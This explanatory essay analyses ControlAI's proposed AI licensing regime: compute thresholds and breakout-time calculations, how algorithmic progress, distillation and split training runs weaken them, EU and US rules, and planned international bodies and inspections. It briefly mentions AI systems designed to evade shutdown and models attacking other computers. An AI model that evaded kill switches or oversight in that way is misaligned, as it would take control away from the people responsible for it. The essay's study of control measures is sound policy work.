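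If each of Tern's 10,000 chips performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the whole run takes 3 million seconds at full speed, or about five weeks. The regulator might issue keys that each cover a tenth of the run. If it then refused to issue another, training would stop within three and a half days. That is quick enough if a company has missed an inspection, but far too slow if a model is attacking other computers. Keys lasting only a few minutes would solve this problem, but a fault in the regulator's system could then halt every licensed data centre in the country.

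The keys could also be more selective. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that an authority could grant time-limited licences to developers that pass an audit, or approve individual training runs. Tern could then use its chips freely for small jobs but could not start a large run without the regulator's signature. *Keep the Future Human* describes location checks, which could let chips switch themselves off if somebody moved them to a forbidden place. Because cryptography ties the software to the hardware, many attackers would have to tamper with the chip itself to get around the controls.

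Miotti calls chips that can check a developer's licence the gold standard, but he does not want governments to wait for them. Inspectors can visit data centres until the technology is ready. The visits would have to continue for some time afterwards, because older chips that can't check licences would still be in use.

AI companies are also building emergency shutdown switches. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. A switch in the chip does not need the model's cooperation, but it would not stop a copy running on a chip without a switch.

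Issuing keys to each company also creates a political danger, because the regulator can easily single one out. That would be harder with a general rule built into every chip, which applies to everyone. The right to sue would help a large company that had been cut off unfairly, but a small one might go bankrupt before the court ruled.

### Who would bear the cost?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a compute threshold puts little burden on industry, because only a few companies can do the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year. This is a good argument for training licences, but the paper discusses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is ten times ControlAI's and would cover fewer companies.

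This argument is much less convincing for the other licences. At their advertised speed, about a hundred Nvidia H100 chips reach the threshold for a compute licence, so universities and small cloud companies could need one. The application licence would affect even more businesses, since a firm that has never trained a model would need a licence to build a product on somebody else's. Automatic approval would make this easier, but the firm would still have to apply and judge whether its changes were significant. Giftson also criticised the licensing framework for lacking equity, according to Longterm Wiki's summary.

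Other critics oppose licensing altogether. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) calls it impractical and anti-competitive, though it supports a dedicated regulator that sets and enforces standards. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* warns about the risks of most people depending on a few developers. If many employers used the same AI to choose staff, for example, it could reject the same applicant everywhere. The article also describes lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, in which companies use regulation to serve their own interests. Sam Altman of OpenAI was among those who had called for a licensing agency.

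OpenAI would have little reason to lobby for ControlAI's full proposal, which would ban what the company is trying to build. But Congress could pass the licensing requirement without the prohibitions. Large companies could then easily afford a licence that some of their smaller rivals could not.

The American brief suggests that fees from licensed companies could fund the regulator, as drug company fees partly fund the Food and Drug Administration. This would save public money, but it creates another risk of capture. If five companies paid equal shares of the budget, revoking one licence could cost the regulator a fifth of its income. Congress could reduce the risk by guaranteeing the regulator's budget regardless of its decisions.

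### What the European Union requires

The European Union already regulates large models by the computation used to train them. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and ControlAI uses the same figure for its training licence. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and keep the model secure. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on how it would enforce them. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, also lists protection for whistleblowers, which ControlAI's briefs do not mention.

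The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models itself and appoint independent experts. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from a British defence think tank, points out that the law lists these powers publicly. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing.

This gives Europe much of the supervision ControlAI wants, but without a licence. A developer notifies the Commission of its model and can continue training without waiting for permission. The Act does not require cloud providers to check whether their customers are allowed to train large models, and it gives the AI Office no power to imprison managers or dissolve a company. The AI Office is also part of the Commission, so it lacks the separate status ControlAI proposes for the American regulator.

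The EU AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, but it is unclear how much the term covers. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it reported a breach in Australia. A regulator that depends on such reports may not know when to use its powers.

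### Licensing without a law in the United States

The United States has no general licensing law for AI, yet in 2026 its government began deciding who could use some of the most capable models. On 2 June, the White House issued an executive order creating a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to powerful models before anyone else. The review period is 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a discussion on LessWrong. The government keeps the threshold for these models secret. Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as quoted in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

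Ten days later, the government used a different power, export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. According to RUSI, Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid difficulties in complying. It had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. The legal site Lawfare, which calls the American arrangement de facto licensing, reported in October that both models had returned on 1 July.

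OpenAI soon faced similar pressure. On 26 June it confirmed that it would initially offer its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations, as Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* reported. It said this should not become "the long-term default". According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration reportedly finished a framework for such models in August but declined to publish it.

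These events answer one doubt about ControlAI's plan, whether a government would ever stop a leading company from selling its best model. The executive order also provides for a government benchmark to determine when a model becomes dangerous. Miotti's proposed test, which compares models with remote workers, is similar but would measure general ability.

But the American system controls who may use a model, whereas the plan mainly concerns whether anyone should build it. Under the June directive, Anthropic could still train a more powerful model while its customers waited for access. The American system also has no independent commission or public standard. In Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one critic calls the system arbitrary and suspects that the administration was less worried about the model than about its long dispute with Anthropic over military uses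 of AI. Nobody outside the government can properly check this suspicion while the criteria are secret.

RUSI describes how a government can capture companies, the reverse of the capture that worries critics of licensing. Without a common standard, each company has to negotiate with the government alone, and one already in political trouble has little power to refuse. Public rules would give companies firmer grounds to resist and make it harder for officials to favour a company that cooperated on something else.

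A permanent system would need legislation, followed by detailed rules from the regulator. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) supports requiring government approval for dangerous AI, but identifies the legal constraints on how American agencies make rules as the largest obstacle. Lutnick needed only a letter, but an agency making rules normally has to publish a draft, consider public comments and defend the final rule in court, which can take years.

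## Where are the compute limits set, and would they hold for 20 years?

ControlAI's licences depend on two numbers, 10²⁵ FLOP for training runs and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for data centres. ControlAI gives both figures in its brief for any country and repeated them in March 2025 in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the White House that Kasten signed.

Both numbers are compute thresholds, above which a legal duty begins. A compute cap is stricter because nobody, or nobody outside an authorised body, may exceed it. *A Narrow Path* combines the two. Companies could exceed a threshold with a licence, but the plan would reserve the most advanced research for a joint international laboratory.

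### Earlier limits were much lower

Miotti and Bilge, who co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, had each proposed compute limits before it. In 2023, Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty with a threshold of 10²¹ FLOP. They also proposed that only a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, could develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Bilge's draft treaty sets one limit for everyone except a joint laboratory and a higher limit for the laboratory itself. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed treaty proposals published since 2023 and found that most had lower thresholds than national laws.

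| Proposal or law | Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's briefs | 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers need a training licence |
| ControlAI's briefs | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Data centres need a compute licence |
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | 10²¹ FLOP | A global compute cap applies |
| MAGIC | 10²⁴ FLOP | Only the consortium may develop models |
| Bilge's treaty | 10²³ FLOP | Only a joint laboratory may develop models |
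| Bilge's treaty | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Nobody may develop models |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes a systemic risk |
| President Biden's executive order, since revoked | 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers had to report to the government |
| Keep the Future Human | 10²⁷ FLOP for training, 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running a model | A cap applies |

For comparison, OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020. The research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in 2025. The Grok 4 estimate is 50 times ControlAI's training threshold. Companies rarely publish these totals now, and the largest runs of 2026 may well be bigger.

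ControlAI's figure of 10²⁵ FLOP is also 10,000 times the 10²¹ FLOP in Miotti's 2023 treaty. Training GPT-3 had taken about 300 times the treaty's figure before the treaty was drafted. The higher limit is far easier to enforce. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a single server with eight of them would pass 10²¹ FLOP in under four days, and inspectors would have had to track individual servers. At 10²⁵ FLOP they could concentrate on a small number of companies. ControlAI can also tell lawmakers that Europe already uses the same number.

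The higher figure also leaves much less safety margin. Bilge's treaty would ban anyone from training a model at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the estimate for GPT-4. Under ControlAI's briefs, a company could train a model with that much compute, or many times more, if the regulator accepted its safety plans.

Miotti and his co-authors considered measures other than training compute. According to Scholefield and colleagues, they noted that a model's parameter count tends to rise with its compute, and they preferred compute because regulators can monitor it more easily. They were more interested in the amount and quality of training data than in parameter count, and mentioned future work on it. But nobody has a standard way to measure data quality, so compute remains the only one of these measures that a regulator could use soon.

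### The limit on a data centre's speed

If the only rule were about training runs, a company could start a forbidden run in secret, and inspectors might learn of it only when the model was finished. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti said the plan would therefore also limit the total computing power of each data centre. He called this "a pretty high limit" and gave no figure. A rule-breaker would then have to smuggle in more chips or spend years on the training run, and governments could enforce the limit without any new technology.

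The idea of breakout time comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a state would need to produce enough material for a bomb once it decided to break the rules. In AI, it means the time a rule-breaker would need to complete a forbidden training run with the hardware it is allowed to hold.

Suppose a data centre has a top speed of S operations per second. It never quite achieves this in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The fraction of the top speed that does useful work is called utilisation, u, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a large run. The data centre therefore completes S × u useful operations per second, and a run of C operations takes

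breakout time = C ÷ (S × u).

With ControlAI's two thresholds, this is 10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁷ × 0.4), or 250 million seconds, which is 7.9 years. The table gives the results for larger sites and larger runs, also at 40% utilisation.

| Speed of the site | Approximate number of H100s | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100 | 7.9 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1,000 | 9.5 months | 7.9 years | 79 years |
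| 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 7.9 years |
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |

The first row is reassuring because anyone with too little compute to need a licence would take most of a decade to reach the training threshold. An inspector who visited once a year would have several chances to notice the training run.

But the compute licence does not limit the speed of a licensed data centre. xAI's Colossus site in Memphis opened in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s, which puts it in the last row. Its owner could complete an unlicensed run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. For sites like this, the regulator would have to rely on continuous monitoring or on chips that only work with permission.

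A cap would give more protection, but only if it were quite low. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take three years only if no data centre could exceed about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 13,000 H100s, roughly an eighth of what Colossus had when it opened. A "pretty high" limit therefore seems unlikely to give a breakout time of several years for runs as large as those companies already do.

Existing sites would then have to shrink or divide. This might be less disruptive than it sounds, because companies also use these chips to answer customers' questions, which can be split between buildings. But all the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, so a cap on each site interferes much more with training than with everyday use, which is what ControlAI would want.

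The regulator would also have to decide which operations to count and what makes a single data centre. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit ones, and some developers already do much of their training in 8-bit. If the law counted only 16-bit operations, the 7.9 years could fall to about four. If it didn't define a single data centre, a company could put up ten buildings on the same campus, connect them with fast cables and call each one a separate site.

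Unlike a limit on the number of chips, a limit on speed still works when Nvidia makes a faster chip, because fewer chips are then needed to reach it. But the forbidden hardware also gets smaller and cheaper, which makes it easier to hide. A hundred thousand chips need a huge building and their own power supply. Eight hundred H100s could do 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a price of $40,000 for each H100. At that price, eight hundred would cost $32 million, which many companies and some criminals could afford.

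### Better methods shorten the breakout time

Algorithmic progress means better methods that let developers reach a given capability with less computation. The think tank CFG estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient every year. If so, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train last year would take a third as much now and a ninth as much next year.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, provided a rough check in January 2026 by training a model to the standard of GPT-2 for about $73. He put the cost of OpenAI's original 2019 run at about $43,000, so the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Some of this came from faster and cheaper chips, so methods must have improved more slowly than that, at least for a model as small as GPT-2.

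Over 20 years, these rates lead to very different thresholds. The table's last column shows how low a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would have to fall to keep covering models as capable as those it covers today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Threshold needed in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 8 times | 58 times | 3,300 times | 3 × 10²¹ FLOP |
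| 2 times | 32 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times | 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| 2.5 times | 98 times | 9,500 times | 91 million times | 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| 3 times | 243 times | 59,000 times | 3.5 billion times | 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |

Taken literally, the bottom right-hand figure means that a single H100 could train a model equal to GPT-4 in three seconds. It is very hard to believe that this will ever be possible. Progress will presumably slow down at some point, but nobody knows when.

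If training efficiency keeps tripling every year, a fixed cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would prevent superintelligence for 20 years only if building it with today's methods took more than 3.5 × 10³⁴ FLOP, about 70 million times the estimate for Grok 4. If Irving is right that superintelligence is two or three years away, building it must take far less compute, because no company could scale up its training runs that much in three years. A cap that stayed at 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore very probably fail well before 20 years had passed.

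Algorithmic progress also makes the breakout times in the earlier table too optimistic. Someone with a data centre of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s who wants a model as good as one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would need 7.9 years if they started now. If they waited two years for better methods, they would need only a ninth of the computation and could finish in another ten and a half months, for a total of less than three years.

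Their training run would use about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the threshold for a licence, so they would not even have broken the rule on training. Over time, a fixed threshold lets developers legally build, without any review, the models it was meant to cover.

### Would the plan slow this progress?

The plan would itself change the rate of improvement. Researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, many of them on the large machines that the plan would restrict. They also increasingly use AI to write and test code, which the plan would forbid when the aim is to improve another AI. If progress depends heavily on either large-scale experiments or AI coding, it should slow once the rules are in force.

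Compute limits might also have the opposite effect and speed up improvements in methods. Today a company that wants a better model can improve its methods or buy more chips. If the law stopped it from buying more chips, it would put its money and its best researchers into improving its methods. Chinese developers have had trouble buying the best American chips, but their models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 came close to much larger Western models with far less training compute.

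The plan would probably slow algorithmic progress, mainly by keeping AI out of AI research. Automated research is the most likely cause of a sudden acceleration, and a ban that worked would remove it. But researchers improved their methods quickly for years before AI could help them much, so governments shouldn't expect the yearly gain to fall to zero. Governments would also struggle to stop these improvements directly, because a better method may be only a few pages of mathematics that anyone can copy.

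### Computation after training

A limit on training compute doesn't restrict inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model. A developer can still let a model reason for longer, or run more copies of it to get more work done.

A calculation shows how much a small site could do. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. This is just under the threshold, so the developer needs no training licence. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, for each token it writes.

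A data centre of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation, could therefore produce 200,000 tokens per second. That is enough to run 4,000 copies of the model, each writing 50 tokens a second, much faster than a person types. Chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training, so the real number might be several hundred copies. Even that many could do a lot of work, though the same site would need about seven years to train the model.

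Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether a threshold should count only the initial training or also later training and inference. Including later training seems clearly right, since developers now get much of a model's reasoning ability from it. Inference is harder to include, because a popular but harmless model might use more computation in a year than a dangerous one run by a single laboratory.

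The limits on data centres help somewhat, because they apply to the hardware however its owner uses it. The regulator would at least learn from a compute licence that a large site exists and who its customers are. Keep the Future Human goes further and proposes a separate cap on how fast anyone may run a model, but that cap, 10²⁰ FLOP/s, is a thousand times the speed of the site in the example.

### Building on a larger model

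Inference also produces training data. CFG describes a loop in which a model produces better answers by thinking for longer, and developers then train the next model on those answers. Distillation similarly gives the developer of a small model some of the benefit of a large model's training without repeating that training.

Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a second company uses its answers to train a small one with 10²⁴ FLOP. If regulators count only the second run, it uses a tenth of the threshold, even though much of the small model's capability comes from the first run, which took place elsewhere and perhaps years earlier.

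*Keep the Future Human* deals with this by defining training compute as every computation that contributed to the model, including the preparation of its data. If another AI produced the data, the computation that went into that AI counts too, and so on back to material that a person has significantly changed. By this count, the small model in the example has used at least 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and needs a licence.

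This is a much better definition, but regulators would find it hard to apply. The second company may not know how much computation went into the large model, since its developer probably keeps that secret. Much of the text on the internet now comes from AI, so a developer who collected it could unknowingly inherit computation from dozens of models. And a company that copied a rival's model by asking it millions of questions from false accounts would not report this to the regulator.

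The definition would also help with models that are already public. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. Anybody with the necessary hardware can download the model and train it further. An ordinary count would start from zero and leave out the compute Meta had already used. No new law can retrieve the copies, so even the best rule would only make clear to honest developers that they need a licence to continue.

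The plan's rule against found systems improving other found systems would cover distillation regardless of the compute count. But regulators would still have to detect it, and they would be least likely to inspect the developers whose own training runs were smallest.

### Spreading a run across many sites

A developer could also avoid the limits by splitting a large training run among data centres that are each too small to need a licence. Eight sites of just under 10¹⁷ FLOP/s could together complete 10²⁵ FLOP in about a year, if they worked as efficiently as a single site.

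Training a model across many scattered computers wouldn't get around the limits, at least with current methods. Miotti pointed out in the Future of Life Institute interview that training depends on how quickly chips can exchange information, and the internet is far slower than the cables inside a data centre. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful decentralised run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of leading models. It adds that replacing one H100 with hundreds of ordinary chips is very poor value, because of delays and lack of memory.

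If Grok 4 represents the leading models, 0.1% of their training compute is 5 × 10²³ FLOP. This is five times the lower limit in Bilge's treaty but only a twentieth of ControlAI's training threshold, so decentralised training is not yet a way around ControlAI's limit. With methods improving threefold every year, in less than three years a decentralised run of the same size would match a run that uses 10²⁵ FLOP today, even if nobody found a better way to connect the sites.

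Eight data centres under one owner are also a greater threat than thousands of volunteers with gaming computers. The data centres have suitable chips, plenty of memory and fast internal connections, so they only need to exchange results over the internet occasionally. A sensible law would count all the hardware that one owner controls or rents as a single total. A company could hide the connection by using several owners, but it would need to buy hundreds of chips and keep dozens of people quiet.

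Miotti's own answer is mostly political. He expects some countries to try this and wants an international system that monitors them, rewards those that join and imposes sanctions on those that cheat. Even without any connection, a laboratory could get around the threshold by training several models that each stay below it and combining them afterwards into a more capable one. Counting all the computation behind the final model, as Aguirre proposes, would cover this as well.

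### How far can regulators lower the limits?

The usual reply is that governments can revise the thresholds. ControlAI would give this job to an expert board, so that each revision would not need a new law. Miotti and Wasil's treaty would have its members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the number, according to Scholefield and colleagues. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, suggested a review every couple of months. Europe's AI Act leaves revisions to the Commission, which has begun to collect outside advice, including *Training Compute Thresholds* by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025).

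If the threshold needs to fall to a third of its level each year, then just before each review it would be three times too high with annual reviews, or 20% too high if the board met every two months. Either error is tolerable given the uncertainty about what level is dangerous. A legislature that took five years to act would leave the threshold 243 times too high, so ControlAI is right to give a board the power to change it.

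The more serious difficulty is how far the limits can fall. At the same rate, the training threshold would have to return in about eight years to the 10²¹ FLOP that Miotti proposed in 2023, which one server can reach in days. The threshold for data centres would also fall, from about a hundred H100s to one in a little over four years.

Regulators might not have to start lowering the data centre threshold at once. Grok 4 used about 50 times as much computation as the training threshold, and its release didn't cause the disaster that ControlAI fears. If regulators tolerated unlicensed models as good as Grok 4 but no better, and wanted a breakout time of at least 7.9 years, they could leave the data centre threshold unchanged until methods were 50 times as efficient as now. They could then lower it by a factor of 100 before it reached a single H100, by which time methods would be 5,000 times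 as efficient as now.

At a factor of three a year, this would take just under eight years. At a factor of two it would take about 12 years, and at 1.5 it would take 21. If the dangerous level is a hundred times higher than Grok 4's, the limits would last about 12 years at the present rate, or 20 years if the rate fell to slightly less than a factor of two a year.

These calculations are rough and depend on a dangerous level that nobody knows, but they suggest that lowering the limits could give the plan around a decade. To reach 20 years, governments would also have to slow algorithmic progress or find a way to control individual chips.

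The second option would be more practical if manufacturers built licence checks into all new AI chips within a few years. Inspectors could never visit every H100 in the world, but these checks could let regulators lower the thresholds well below what inspections alone could enforce. Older chips would remain a problem, and so would powerful consumer chips, which most governments would be very reluctant to license. After six years at the present rate, the data centre threshold would be low enough to include a good gaming computer.

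### Rules that apply at any size

The plan's prohibitions also apply below the compute thresholds, since Miotti never meant the limits to work alone. His group, ControlAI, opposes the ban on new data centres that some American campaigners want, arguing that it does not directly address the risk and would still allow somebody to build dangerous AI. A limit on the speed of data centres would have the same weakness on its own. Restricting hardware gives governments time and makes large projects easier to find, while the prohibitions restrict what anyone may build with the hardware that remains.

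Several rules protect better than one only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Algorithmic progress weakens the prohibitions as well as the compute limits, because it lets dangerous work move below the thresholds, where nobody is checking. A licensed company would have inspectors, records and a safety plan, so it would have trouble breaking a prohibition unnoticed. A company below the thresholds would have none of these. The prohibitions would still apply to it, but the regulator might not know it existed until an employee came forward or its model did some damage.

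### Comparing AI with remote workers

Miotti's proposed test is meant to deal with this, because an AI that outperformed remote workers would count as having crossed the compute threshold however little computation went into it. He prefers real work partly because the usual tests mainly compare one AI with another. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he accepted that the first attempts would be crude, and compared them to the early study of temperature, when people put one hand in cold water and the other in hot and wrote down what they felt. Docker, the interviewer, suggested that websites where companies hire freelancers might provide a natural version of the test, since they would show when customers began to choose AI over people.

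Whether today's models would pass depends on how much of a job the AI has to do, which the proposal doesn't specify. A remote bookkeeper, for example, matches invoices to payments, and an AI can do that quickly from clear instructions. But the bookkeeper also remembers that a certain client always pays late, notices when a new instruction contradicts an old one, and knows when to call someone. A test made up of separate tasks would include a lot of work like matching invoices and very little of the rest.

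If the regulator tested separate tasks, the leading models of late 2026 would probably already have crossed the threshold in some occupations. Anthropic reported near-maximum results for fixing bugs and reproducing published research, and people earn a living from both. The models would do best where the instructions are complete and the answers are easy to check.

An AI probably still couldn't replace a remote worker for several months with no more supervision than a person needs. Programming is one of the jobs that AI does best, yet in early 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was mid-2028. Most remote jobs have vaguer instructions than programming and fewer ways to check the result.

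For the largest models, the choice between these versions makes little practical difference, because their developers need a training licence anyway. It matters for smaller models below the compute threshold. Distillation and better methods soon let these models do what only the largest could do before, so a test of separate tasks would eventually bring many of them under licensing. The regulator would then have to examine hundreds of models from small companies, most of them harmless. A test of whole jobs would cover far fewer models but would trigger much later.

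Miotti thinks the danger starts once AI is as generally capable as a person, so a test that an AI passes only by outperforming remote workers would give warning at about the moment the danger begins. Elsewhere in the interview, he recommends estimating where the dangerous level lies and stopping well short of it, as engineers do with bridges. Applied here, this would mean requiring a licence once an AI could do perhaps half of a remote worker's job. Many models that companies already sell might meet that standard.

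## Which international bodies would enforce the limits?

If a national regulator stops a company from training a model, the company can move the work to a country without a regulator. *A Narrow Path* deals with this in two stages. In Phase 0, countries sign a treaty with common red lines for AI development, which each country enforces through its own laws and licences. In Phase 1, they set up permanent institutions to make the agreement last.

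The treaty alone would commit every government to the same prohibitions, but no government could be sure the others were enforcing them. Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would require each country to report where it keeps "large concentrations" of advanced hardware. A commenter pointed out that the draft did not define "large concentrations", which could mean a hundred chips or a hundred thousand.

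It makes sense to start with the treaty because governments could sign it soon after agreeing on the wording, whereas an inspectorate needs trained staff and rights of access that each member has to write into law. But until the inspectors were ready, governments would have to rely on their own intelligence agencies to find out who was cheating, and the agreement would be at its most fragile.

### What would keep the agreement stable?

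The first condition for stability in Phase 1 is non-proliferation, which means keeping the most dangerous AI systems from spreading. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti said this matters because every additional country or company with such a system could misuse it or lose control of it, and because proliferation puts pressure on governments that have restrained their own companies.

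Non-proliferation would limit which models a developer could publish for anyone to download. Miotti sympathises with people who support open models because they fear government overreach, but he thinks nobody can safely publish a model above a certain level of danger, since some of the world's eight billion people are terrorists.

Stability also requires an international structure, credible verification and benefits for members. Governments that already accept the danger care most about verification, because they need to know that others are holding back too. Benefits matter more to those that doubt the danger or think they could grow faster outside the agreement. Miotti would offer members a share in the results of joint research.

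### The International AI Safety Commission

The International AI Safety Commission (IASC) would monitor its members' stocks of computing power, confirm that each has a licensing system, and check that they enforce the plan's safety conditions. It would also help members monitor one another. Miotti models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

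The commission would supervise national regulators without replacing them. Tern would still apply to its national regulator for a training licence. The commission would check that the regulator was doing its job properly and that the country had reported all its large training runs.

An earlier proposal, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), divides this work using two compute thresholds. Below the lower threshold, developers could work as usual. Between the two, they would need approval from a regulator certified by the international body. Above the higher threshold, only the international body could train a model. Withdrawing certification could be a useful penalty, because the international body could use it against a weak regulator without expelling the whole country.

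Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would make certification more valuable by allowing only countries with a certified system to import the most advanced chips. A country that let its regulator become lax would risk losing access to the chips its companies needed.

In the interview, Miotti did not explain how the commission's members would vote, which could determine whether the commission worked. The IAEA has a board of 35 countries that takes most decisions by majority, so a country cannot veto a finding against itself. If IASC required unanimity, any member could protect its own companies or hold up the regular lowering of the compute thresholds. Majority voting would avoid this, but the most powerful members might refuse to let smaller ones outvote them on national security.

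Other proposals divide the work differently. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, a monitoring agency, a joint laboratory, and a way to settle disputes. Scholefield and colleagues would rely on a network of AI safety institutes. The network would be quicker to start because several countries already have such institutes, but each institute belongs to a government with an interest in the outcome.

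China formally proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, argues that the organisation should be established by treaty and have the authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. Such an organisation could take on much of IASC's work, but only if its members also accepted limits on what they could build.

### From MAGIC to GUARD

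A Narrow Path also proposes a joint laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). It could do more advanced research than private companies, under security as strict as a national security project's. Member countries would receive the results once GUARD had proved them safe. Miotti describes GUARD as an outlet for competition, since countries that want powerful AI could build it together instead of racing each other and perhaps developing superintelligence.

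Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed an earlier version of this idea in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a year before the plan. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would make cloud providers block any training run above the limit, and would later restrict non-members' access to advanced chips.

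MAGIC would be far more secretive than an ordinary research institute. A Narrow Path suggests putting it in a neutral location such as Singapore and using computers with no internet connection. Researchers would work in separate groups and undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". Anybody who revealed secrets could go to prison, and former staff could not work on similar projects elsewhere.

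The research would start with models about as capable as GPT-4. MAGIC would try to build equally capable models that it could prove safe, and would then make them gradually more powerful. If it could not prove a model safe, it would stop until somebody made a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged that they had little evidence for safer designs and that concentrating the research in one place might slow it down. As a compromise, they suggested a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be harder to secure than a single site.

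In *Taking control*, Miotti added an emergency system. Officials would monitor AI development for danger, raise an alarm, and then halt a training run or withdraw a model. He wanted regular drills, in which a government might take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes to test whether it could. The drills are sensible whatever one thinks of the rest of the plan, because a shutdown procedure that nobody has practised may well fail in an emergency.

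MAGIC would also set the compute limit, although it would be the only institution exempt from it. This would give the laboratory a conflict of interest, since it might keep the limit low to preserve its monopoly or judge its own experiments too leniently. A Narrow Path separates setting the limit from running the laboratory, which is a clear improvement provided that IASC can inspect GUARD as thoroughly as it inspects anyone else.

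Neither proposal has come close to adoption. Miotti's 2023 timetable had most of the major AI powers signing a treaty within 12 months of Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, but they signed no such treaty in that time.

### How would inspectors check compliance?

Suppose IASC wants to check Halden, the cloud provider that rents 10,000 chips to Tern. Inspectors could use sales and customs records to see how many chips Halden has bought, then visit the data centre and compare the serial numbers with those records. Tern's licensed run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP should take the 10,000 chips about three months at 40% utilisation. If Halden's logs showed Tern using all of them for nine months, the inspectors would ask what Tern had done with them for the other six.

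Most of the monitoring needs no new technology. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a summary of the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed, lists customs and financial data, compulsory reports of chip sales, and remote monitoring of data centres and their energy use. It also lists routine inspections and challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice. An international institution could do this work so that rival countries would not have to inspect each other's laboratories.

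Governments may not use a right to demand inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, and its members went more than 25 years without requesting one. A government may fear revealing how it learned about a suspicious site, or worry that the accused country will demand an inspection in return. IASC would probably find more violations if its own staff could choose which sites to inspect.

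Energy use is a good way to find large data centres, but not small ones. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and perhaps twice that with its share of the servers and cooling. A site with 100,000 H100s would therefore use about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes, which is hard to hide. But 800 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a year using only about one megawatt, which an ordinary factory can also use.

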